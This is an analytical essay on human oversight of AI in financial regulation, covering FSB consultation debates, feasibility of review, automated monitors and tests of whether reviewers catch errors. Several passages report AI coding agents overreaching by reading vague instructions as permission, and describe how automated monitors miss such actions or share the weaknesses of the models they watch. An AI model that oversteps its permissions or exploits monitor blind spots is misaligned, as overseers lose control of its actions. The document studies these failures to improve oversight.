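- The risk of the use should set the minimum level of oversight, so that a small firm cannot run a dangerous system with fewer controls because it is small.
- A firm should reassess a system whenever it does something outside its documented scope.

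Its argument for the presumption is that agents can cause harm faster than people can notice and repair it. This supports limits and approvals set up in advance, especially for payments that a bank cannot recover. The argument less clearly supports having a person watch an agent work, since that person would also be too slow.

Better Markets' evidence of harm supports its request for mandatory bias testing more directly than it supports the presumption against autonomy. Better Markets cited a student lender that paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, after its AI underwriting model produced discriminatory outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. The model used the loan default rates of applicants' colleges, which penalised graduates of historically Black colleges even if they had strong credit. Someone who compared refusal rates across groups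 would have had a better chance of noticing this than a reviewer who saw one application at a time.

GFMA and Better Markets both supported technology-neutral practices and wanted firms to stay accountable for what their AI does. They disagreed mainly about who should bear the burden of proof. GFMA would let a firm assess a use and choose the oversight, while Better Markets would have the firm start with human control over consequential decisions by AI agents and justify removing it.

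#### What changed in the final text

According to DIGIT's summary, the final practice on human oversight still calls for effective human supervision in proportion to the risks, complexity and autonomy of each AI use. This is close to the draft, so GFMA does not seem to have won a clear exemption for low-risk uses, although proportionality leaves firms a lot of room to decide how much supervision each use needs.

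The larger changes concerned AI agents. The draft had already suggested human approval at "appropriate checkpoints", such as high-risk actions or steps outside the agent's original task, and triggers for moving between forms of oversight, based on performance or users' requests. The final text calls for clear approval triggers and closer oversight of higher-risk uses. A bank that follows it will find it harder to leave the checkpoints vague, but can still choose the risk threshold itself.

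This moved the text somewhat closer to Better Markets' position, but press accounts of it mention neither a presumption against full autonomy nor a named person accountable for each high-risk use. Better Markets had also asked for a review at least every 18 to 24 months, and after serious incidents or jumps in capability, a more specific commitment than the FSB's promise of updates.

The FSB made one of the changes GFMA wanted when it dropped its comparison of agents to employees. GFMA had argued that firms should focus on accountability and on being able to trace what an agent did. It is hard to know how much its letter mattered, because other respondents may have made the same point and the Hugging Face incident gave the FSB a separate reason to doubt the comparison. According to The Express Tribune, the FSB attributed its stronger advice on agents to feedback, growing interest among financial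 firms and the distinct risks of the technology. That explanation does not show which comments persuaded it.

### How capture occurs

Industry can shape the result before a consultation opens. The FSB's draft drew on inputs from stakeholders "including financial institutions and their technology vendors". Officials need this help to write a sensible draft, but they have usually settled its structure before the public sees it, and later comments tend to change details. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. They found that industry had far more contact with officials than public-interest groups did before the agency published its proposals. Industry also sent more than 80% of the later comments, while public-interest groups sent about 4%.

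Firms also supply many of the examples regulators learn from. Better Markets noted that nearly all the case studies in the FSB's draft were success stories, apart from one in which a bank declined to deploy an underperforming model. Even an honest bank would rather have a regulator publish that it cut fraud losses by 20% than that its AI agent sent money to the wrong people. Officials who read only success stories will probably underestimate how often people need to step in.

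Standards committees have a similar imbalance. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the European AI standards committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Membership shows who is present when the committee decides, for example, how much a reviewer needs to know about a model, but not whose proposals it adopts. Companies also have much of the necessary expertise.

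Some evidence suggests that such imbalances affect results. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments on US federal rules with the changes that agencies made. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that businesses wanted, and showed no similar tendency towards other commenters. Capture could explain this, but so could businesses sending better information. Officials cannot easily tell which is happening in their own agency, because those who have heard a good argument from only one side will feel that it persuaded them on its merits.

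### What each safeguard can do

Publishing submissions is the easiest safeguard. The FSB publishes responses unless a respondent asks it not to, which lets anyone check GFMA's claims against Better Markets'. But JPMorgan Chase also thanked the FSB for roundtables connected with the consultation, and the written responses don't show what participants said there. A regulator could publish the date, attendees and main points of each meeting, including those before the first draft. Firms will sometimes have good reasons to keep information confidential, such as the rules that trigger a fraud alert. The regulator can then publish a summary and explain how much weight it gave to the information that others could not check.

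Publishing responses helps only if someone reads them and the regulator has to deal with them, so regulators should also give reasons for their decisions. For each major request, the regulator can state whether it agreed, what evidence it relied on and what it changed. US courts can overturn a federal rule if the agency ignored significant comments, so agencies take responding to them seriously. The FSB faces no such pressure, because its practices are not binding. Giving reasons can also become a formality, since a skilled official can write a polite rejection of almost any request. Reasons are more useful when they include numbers. If a regulator accepts that human approval would be too expensive, it should publish the review time and volume it assumed, so that a reviewer who knows those figures are wrong can object.

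Neither of these brings in people who never respond. Better Markets asked the FSB to seek out consumer, labour, civil-rights and community-banking groups, but inviting them does not cover the cost of taking part. There are precedents for funding participants or giving them seats on committees. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act lets an agency pay the expenses of committee members who could not otherwise afford to take part. The EU can fund organisations that represent consumers and workers in standards work, although they do not get a vote alongside the national standards bodies. Patients' representatives are members of the European Medicines Agency's committee on medicines for rare diseases.

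If a regulator paid three representatives $600 a day for 20 days each, it would spend $36,000, which is less than 1% of what the requirement in the earlier example would cost one lender in a year. Choosing the representatives is harder. An advocacy group may have different priorities from the people it speaks for, and a group that depends on the regulator's money may hesitate to criticise it. An independent body can award the funding to reduce that hesitation. The regulator can also approach people directly, for instance by interviewing refused applicants or reading complaints to an ombudsman. It should also speak to reviewers directly, without their managers present.

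The last safeguard is for the regulator to keep the final decision. If a committee needs everyone's agreement, a firm that is happy with the current rules can block any change. The regulator can prevent this by announcing at the start that it will write the rule itself if there is no agreement by a certain date. It can also use different forms of dialogue for different questions. For example, it could ask a forum how long a review takes, and hold an open consultation before deciding for itself which customers should get one.

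Formal authority does not help a regulator much if all its information comes from industry. The FCA based its examples of good and poor AI practice on supervisory work and tests with firms as well as on conversations with industry, so it could compare what firms told it with what its own staff had seen. A regulator without a source like that may make every decision itself and still rely entirely on the industry's estimates of what human oversight would cost.

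## Testing industry claims about technical feasibility

A firm that tells a regulator human oversight is not feasible may mean that its system acts too fast, that it makes too many decisions, that nobody can understand its outputs, or that reviewers would cost too much. Firms often combine these claims, but each needs different evidence, so a regulator can start by asking which one the firm is making. A form of oversight is technically feasible if people can carry it out with the available tools and staff, at the speed and volume of the AI use. Cost is separate, and the FSB's June 2026 draft listed "resource effectiveness" apart from technical feasibility among the factors in choosing a form of oversight.

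| Claim | Evidence to request | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts too fast | Logs of the time between an output and the point where its effect becomes hard to reverse | The regulator's engineers, or the operator of the payment or trading network |
| There are too many decisions | Daily and peak volumes, timed reviews of a random sample, and how risk varies between cases | The reviewers themselves, and supervisors who can compare firms |
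| Nobody can understand the outputs | A trial in which reviewers judge cases with known answers, and the accuracy of a simpler model | Independent model testers, with access from the supplier |
| Review costs too much | Wages, staff numbers, and the losses to the firm and its customers that review would prevent | Auditors and economists |

Industry claims about feasibility should be checked by someone who does not depend on the firm. EthicAI, a British company that sells assessments of AI governance, told the FSB that there is a gap between what organisations attest to and what independent assessors find. EthicAI has a commercial interest in this argument, and an assessor that a firm chooses and pays may hesitate to contradict it. A regulator can choose the assessor itself and make the firm pay, as the FCA can when it orders a "skilled person" review of a British financial firm.

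### Speed

Whether a person can intervene depends less on how fast a system computes than on how long people have to reverse its effects. Suppose a bank's model approves a transfer in 50 milliseconds. If the money leaves at once and the bank cannot recall it, nobody has time to step in, but if the bank can hold the transfer for an hour, a reviewer can use that hour to check it. Even if the bank is right that holding every instant payment would ruin the service, it could still hold the few that are large and go to a new recipient.

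Where any delay would defeat the purpose, people can set limits in advance. The FSB's draft also suggested restricting AI agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person must execute each payment. This gives up some of the benefit of automation, but it shows that designers partly choose how fast a system runs.

### Volume

Suppose an insurer's software decides 50,000 claims a day and a proper review takes four minutes (all figures are illustrative). Reviewing every decision would take 3,333 hours a day. If each reviewer works six productive hours a day, the insurer would need about 556 reviewers. If it reviewed only the riskiest 5%, it would need about 28.

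An insurer of that size might reasonably refuse to hire 556 people, but it would struggle to argue that hiring 28 is infeasible. The two sides then have to negotiate which 2,500 cases a person should review. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, there are 500 errors a day, and a random 5% of cases would contain about 25 of them. A good risk score might put 300 in the riskiest 5%, leaving 200 that no reviewer sees. Reviewing the riskiest 10% would take another 28 people and might include 75 more errors. It is more useful for the two sides to argue about whether those errors justify 28 more salaries than about whether human review is possible.

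The regulator and the insurer also have to agree on which claims count as "riskiest." If the insurer ranks claims by how much it might overpay, its reviewers will see large payouts and few wrongly refused claimants. The regulator should ask for the formula and for evidence of what it misses, which the insurer can get only by reviewing some of the cases it ranked as safe. Reviewing a random sample of 200 of those cases a day, at a more careful eight minutes each, would take four or five more reviewers. Over 20 working days, the sample would contain about 17 errors, enough to notice if the error rate doubled.

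Sometimes a firm can have people review the rules behind its decisions instead of each decision. The Asian Banker described a case from the FSB's draft in which a bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. Even at ten seconds per signal, checking them all would take about 37,000 people. Instead, an AI agent proposes detection rules, and the bank's fraud analysts approve each new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Human approval makes sense here because one bad rule can affect thousands of customers. But a rule that looks reasonable can still block the wrong payments, so customers also need a quick way to challenge a block.

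### Understanding

Reviewers can often tell whether an output is right without knowing how the model produced it. For example, a claims handler can check a refusal against the policy and the claimant's documents. The industry argument that nobody can understand the output is stronger for predictions, such as a 12% chance that a borrower will default, because no document in the file confirms them.

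For predictions, the regulator can ask what the firm would lose by using a simpler model. GFMA quoted the European Central Bank's opinion that models such as linear and logistic regressions "are inherently interpretable and transparent", so a lender can compare its complex model with one of these. The simpler model may perform about as well. One bank in the FSB's draft postponed a machine-learning model for trading after tests showed that it did not consistently beat the existing model and its complexity made it harder to assess. If the complex model is much more accurate, GFMA's view that firms should be able to use it with suitable controls is reasonable.

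AI agents raise a different problem because they can produce long records that may or may not count as explanations. GFMA asked regulators to work out with industry whether reasoning traces and action logs are enough. The two deserve different weight. An action log records which files an agent opened or which payments it tried to make, and a reviewer can compare that with the task. A reasoning trace is the model's own account, which can be persuasive and wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the AI company's automated check on the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations so that they could not lead the check to a bad decision. The check performed worse when the company included both the explanations and the results of the agent's actions.

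A firm may also be able to involve people earlier. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguished setups in which a person can only stop the system, makes one choice at the end, or works with it throughout. They found that more involvement makes it harder to say who is responsible for the result, but argued that the third setup has the greatest potential for safety, partly because the system has to present intermediate steps that people can interpret. A firm that says people can't understand its final outputs should therefore explain why nobody could check the earlier steps.

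### Cost

In the insurance example, each reviewer handles 90 cases a day. If a reviewer costs $60,000 a year and works 250 days, each review costs about $2.67. Reviewing every case would cost about $33 million a year, and reviewing the riskiest 5% about $1.7 million. The insurer can use the cost per review in the test of whether review pays. The regulator can publish its own estimate for others to criticise, as California's privacy regulator did for its rules on automated decisions.

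A firm can also create the shortage of qualified reviewers it complains about. According to DIGIT, the FSB's final report listed workforce deskilling among the risks of AI. If an insurer dismisses its experienced claims handlers when it automates, it may truthfully say two years later that it has nobody qualified to review the software. A regulator can prevent this by asking, before the firm automates, who will review the software.

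### Feasibility clauses in rules

Rules often qualify their requirements by feasibility. The FSB's draft said that firms design AI to allow meaningful human oversight "as far as technically possible". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains similar words, "when technically feasible", but they affect only how suppliers provide for oversight. Suppliers must still design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They can build oversight measures into the system when technically feasible, identify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The FSB's wording qualifies the aim itself, so a bank could read it as permission to use a system that nobody can oversee.

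Clauses that require human oversight only where technically feasible leave open whose abilities count. A bank with old software may be unable to pause an AI agent mid-task, while a competitor does so every day. If each firm's own abilities set the standard, the firm that invested least gets the lightest duty. A regulator can avoid this by judging feasibility against what comparable firms and suppliers already do.

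Elsewhere, the FSB's draft made the feasibility of human oversight a factor in assessing how risky a use is. Feasibility fits better there, provided that firms restrict uses that are hard to oversee.

### Setting a date instead

A requirement based on what is feasible now gives firms little reason to develop better tools, and some reason not to disclose tools they already have. Regulators can instead set a standard that firms cannot yet meet and a deadline for meeting it.

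In 1970, the US Congress required cars from the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models. Manufacturers had no proven way to achieve this and said the deadline was impossible. In 1973, after a federal appeals court found that the EPA had not adequately justified refusing to postpone the deadline, the agency allowed an extra year with weaker interim limits. The law sped up the technology, and most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. But the manufacturers were partly right about the deadline. Congress granted further delays, and the full cuts took effect only in 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide.

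This approach suits oversight tools that engineers know how to build but firms have not installed, such as complete action logs or holds on doubtful payments. It is riskier when the regulator requires a full explanation of how a large language model reached an answer, because researchers do not yet know how to provide one. If no method appears by the deadline, either firms must stop using the models or the regulator must back down. The regulator also needs a rule for the years before the deadline. It could require what is feasible now, restrict the most harmful uses, and use supervised trials to check whether the new tools are on schedule.

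### Automated monitoring as an alternative

Firms often propose replacing manual review with AI-in-the-loop oversight, in which software alerts a person when something looks wrong. GFMA wanted this option for low-risk uses. It also argued that monitoring during operation matters more for agents, because their capabilities may change after a firm approves them. Some regulators are interested too. The Asian Banker reported that members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI.

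Some of the best evidence for automated monitoring comes from coding. Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. In the newer "auto mode", a separate model checks any action that could do real damage. A quick filter flags suspicious actions, and the model then reasons about those before allowing or blocking them. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to take over.

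Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Adding human review to the automated check would have helped little, because the testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed.

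Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, and the testers may have been less careful than they would have been with their own files. The result is also hard to apply to other fields, because a command that deletes a database looks dangerous to anyone who reads it carefully, while a wrong loan refusal can look just like a correct one. Even so, the gap is large enough that a regulator should not assume a person clicking "approve" is the safer option.

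### How people supervise agents in practice

Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission requests, according to the same article. This does not prove carelessness, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. But users also started 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about system commands.

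They were much more critical when the agent presented a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some probably preferred a different approach, so this does not show that people would catch dangerous plans, but it suggests that they pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to a stream of small ones.

Experience also changes how people supervise agents. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. A rule requiring approval of every step would push them back towards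 the kind of review that the testers did badly.

### When the monitor shares the system's weaknesses

An automated monitor may fail in the same cases as the system it watches. Shankar Siva, a governance and risk adviser who responded to the FSB's consultation, noted that several of the draft's triggers for human attention, such as a low confidence score, come from the AI itself. Siva warned that "a system that is confidently wrong will not summon its own supervisor", and proposed checking whether the trigger, the information the person receives and the means of stopping the system are each independent of it. If any of them is not, the firm should treat the arrangement as part of the system and compensate with other controls.

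Claude Code's automated check partly passes this test. It can block an action without the agent's cooperation, and it is not given the agent's explanations. But it runs on another of Anthropic's models, so the two may misread a situation in the same way. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, the check missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, much as an agent does when it takes a vague instruction as permission.

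A monitor can be much less useful if it shares weaknesses with the model it checks. Suppose the insurer adds a monitor that catches 89% of its 500 daily errors, leaving 55. If the monitor shares the flaw behind 100 of those errors and misses them all, it misses 144 in total, even if it catches 89% of the other 400. Siva added that if many financial firms rely on the same underlying model, one flaw could cause errors at all of them and keep them all from noticing. A monitor from a different supplier may help, but models that learned from similar data can still share weaknesses.

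A regulator can ask for tests on cases that the monitor's developer has not seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran such tests for Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened its monitor against one set of simulated attacks, Apollo tested it on a second set it had withheld, and the monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were unusually malicious, so the figures do not measure how often the monitor fails in ordinary use.

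Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. A regulator could similarly require human review of the insurer's 2,500 higher-risk decisions and accept automated monitoring of the other 47,500, provided that people keep checking a random sample of them.

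## Measuring whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Human review protects people only if reviewers notice the wrong decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to find benefit fraud, and in many cases it accused people and took money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, according to Crootof and colleagues. Among accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were still wrong, an error rate few regulators would knowingly accept. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the reviewers helped.

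### Whether a weak requirement is better than none

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argued that research supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging which outputs are wrong. Police in London, for example, believed that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants whom the software had recommended for release.

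Green also argued that an ineffective oversight requirement can do harm. Legislators and the public may accept a flawed system because a person is supposed to check it, and that person then takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

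Whether a weak oversight requirement is worse than none depends on what would happen without it. If an agency would use the algorithm anyway, a reviewer who catches 30% of its errors is probably better than no reviewer. But if a legislature allows the algorithm only because review is promised, the requirement should be compared with not using the algorithm at all, and the 70% of errors that the reviewer misses count against it. Green's proposal addresses the second case by requiring an agency to publish its reasons for using the algorithm and evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved both.

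Some of the evidence is positive. Green noted that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Because the evidence is mixed, regulators need to measure how well oversight works in each use.

### Choosing what to measure

The right measure depends on the person's role. Crootof and colleagues distinguished nine roles, and the table lists suggested measures for three of them. The first three rows are all forms of correction, which is a single role in their classification.

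| Purpose | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors | The share of errors caught, and the share of correct outputs wrongly overturned |
| Correcting bias | Differences in outcomes between groups, before and after review |
| Adapting decisions to unusual circumstances | How often reviewers spot relevant facts that the system ignores, such as a patient's refusal of blood transfusions |
| Taking over when the system fails | Performance in unannounced drills |
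| Justifying decisions | Whether the reasons given are the real ones, and whether people can use them to contest the decision |

### Whether people and AI do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The second result does not support the claim by one of the speakers in Alberta that a person paired with a model does better than either alone.

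Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended heavily on which was better at the task. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This is a problem for human oversight, because organisations often adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff.

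Most of those experiments used older types of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, the combination did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). AI agents selected and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the pattern matches their earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies. So the speaker's claim is wrong on average, though it holds for some tasks. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, although this may reflect other features of those experiments.

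Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for the others, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Doctors gained more from AI in a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, in which Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested AI as a first and as a second opinion and found that both improved diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews these trials, notes that doctors using AI still did not clearly outperform AI alone.

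In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with citations and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the assistant alone was right in 87.5% of the same 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher if they had accepted all of its answers.

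The assistant was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34%. Before they saw its advice, they had been right in 48 of the 92. They therefore did better on these questions without the assistant, even though it helped them overall. The assistant used Llama 4 Scout, which newer models have surpassed. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, but those could be harder to spot.

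Human review may still be worthwhile when AI is more accurate. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may prevent the few errors that do the most damage, but accuracy scores usually count every error equally. A regulator can ask a firm for results from people alone, AI alone and both together, with serious errors shown separately.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias affects experts as well as novices. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong, so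 the figures don't predict performance with a real product.

Reviewers can also miss errors in more ordinary work. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reported that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, which implies catch rates of 25% to 35%.

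Some reviewers trust AI too little. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, AI assistance brought no average improvement because the radiologists gave its output too little weight, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. If a firm responds to automation bias by telling staff to be more sceptical, they may therefore wrongly overturn more decisions.

Bias in an AI system is particularly hard to notice one case at a time. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair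 AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

Time pressure seems to make mistakes worse, though perhaps not more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI help. In about 7% of 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. That share was similar with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure, though there were too few such cases for a firm statistical test. People also defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

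Reviewers can also lose the skills they need. Someone who used to decide 40 claims a day and now mostly approves the software's decisions gets less practice, but still has to recognise the cases the software gets wrong. Crootof and colleagues call this "skill fade". A firm can check for it by having reviewers decide some cases each month without seeing the AI's output, and comparing their accuracy with earlier results. Deciding these cases also gives reviewers practice.

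Finally, a reviewer may notice an error but lack the authority to correct it. Chiodo and colleagues use the term "trivial monitoring" for oversight in which the reviewer can only stop the system. A benefits officer in that position could block a payment that looks too low but could not raise it, which might leave the claimant worse off. Reviewers may also hesitate to use the authority they formally have, for instance because their manager questions every override. Extra training would do little to fix either problem.

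### What training and design can improve

Training has not eliminated automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which all the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training. They could consult ChatGPT on six fictional cases, and the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions that one group received, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The other group scored 84.9%, and the group that received the errors scored about 14 percentage points lower, the newsletter AI-Rx reported. Because every physician had the training, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the bias.

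Having an AI explain its answers has had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in their 2024 analysis, but in 2026 they found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians sometimes started with the right answer and then got a wrong one from the assistant. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such cases when no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 when one did.

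Citations seem more useful when a reviewer can check a specific fact. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool that helps people check whether debt claims meet legal requirements before a court rules against someone who hasn't responded. The tool raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by more than 25%. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed. Checking a balance against the cited document takes less judgement than deciding whether a medical article supports a diagnosis.

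Another option is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's output. Green cited experiments in which this improved results, but it does not fully solve the problem. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and in cases where the assistant was wrong, they still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct first answers. First answers are also useful for measurement because they show whether the reviewer would have been right without the AI.

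### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A firm usually can't calculate its catch rate from ordinary records, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. It can get round this by planting errors it knows about, much as Anthropic did when it put a dangerous command in front of Claude Code's testers. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Collect real errors from appeals, complaints and audits, and reproduce them in otherwise ordinary cases.
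2. Mix these cases into reviewers' normal work, sparingly enough that errors don't become noticeably more common.
3. Record separately whether the reviewer noticed each error and whether the final decision changed.
4. Record how often the same reviewers overturn correct outputs.
5. Remove the planted cases before they affect anyone.

If reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. The approximate 95% interval is

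p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of planted errors. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 7 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 53% to 67%. With only 50 planted errors, it would run from about 46% to 74%. The formula treats each error as a separate test. If a few reviewers handle all the cases and differ greatly in skill, the true uncertainty is larger, and the firm should report each reviewer's results as well as the average.

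The regulator can use the measured catch rate to test whether review is worthwhile, taking the low end of the confidence interval to be cautious. Serious errors need their own estimate, because reviewers can have a high average catch rate and still miss many of them. Even if reviewers catch all 30 planted errors of a serious type, their true miss rate for that type could be as high as about 10%.

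The planted errors should include missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers, which caught between 30 and 71 of them. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI judges were better at finding omissions in doctors' notes when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one. A similar checklist might help human reviewers, though that experiment doesn't show whether it would.

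Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. The firm can check by having an experienced person decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. If this turns up many errors of a kind the test didn't include, the firm should add that kind to the next test.

Managers may object that secret tests treat staff as suspects. A firm can ease this concern by telling reviewers that it plants errors, without saying when, and by using the results to improve workloads and the screens reviewers work with before judging individuals. Otherwise reviewers have a reason to flag anything doubtful, which would raise both the catch rate and the number of correct decisions they overturn.

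### Why override rates mislead

Firms often know how frequently reviewers override an AI system, but this figure doesn't show how many of the system's errors they catch. Suppose two teams each review 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong, and each team overturns 300. The first team corrects 150 errors and overturns 150 correct decisions. The second corrects 30 errors and overturns 270 correct decisions. Both teams have an override rate of 3%, but the first catches 75% of the errors and the second catches 15%.

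A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If the system made 20 errors in 10,000 decisions, a perfect reviewer would override 0.2% of the decisions, and someone who approved everything would override none. Green noted that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A firm that wanted to avoid that classification could encourage staff to overturn a few decisions whether or not they were wrong. Override rates can still serve as a warning. If one reviewer's rate suddenly drops to zero, for example, a manager should find out why.

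Reviewers can also notice errors without their recorded actions showing it. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they changed their own ratings about as often after seeing a planted error (21%) as after a correct output (17%). The changed ratings alone therefore gave little sign that the experts had noticed the errors.

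### Accountability for the whole process

In May 2026, financial officials questioned whether checking individual outputs adequately controls generative AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on Risk.net, attributes this view to executives at the Bank of England and the FSB, although another version of the article names the International Organization of Securities Commissions instead of the FSB. The officials wanted financial institutions to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would for work done without AI. Firms had already told the Bank of England in February that their usual controls were under strain, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*.

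Firms would save money if they needed fewer reviewers, but the experiments support the officials' position without relying on firms' claims. That position also puts responsibility on people who can address the causes of errors. A senior manager can replace a poor model, hire more reviewers or withdraw the system, while a reviewer with two minutes per case can only try to catch the errors. This could reduce the scapegoating that Green described in Detroit.

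Accountability for the process works best when the firm can find and correct errors. If a bank's software charges the wrong fee, the bank can refund it and fix the software. But some payments can't be recalled, and an inquiry into a wrongful deportation may come too late to help the person deported. Reviewing such decisions before they take effect gives each person a chance to avoid the harm, even if the reviewer misses many errors.

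Human reviewers may not catch enough errors. With a 60% catch rate, 40 of every 100 irreversible errors would still get through. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce this to 16 if the two made their mistakes independently, but they may well miss the same errors, especially if both see the AI's answer first. ZEW (2023), a policy brief from a German economic research institute, argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. For an irreversible decision, the firm would then have to limit what the system may do or not use AI for the decision.

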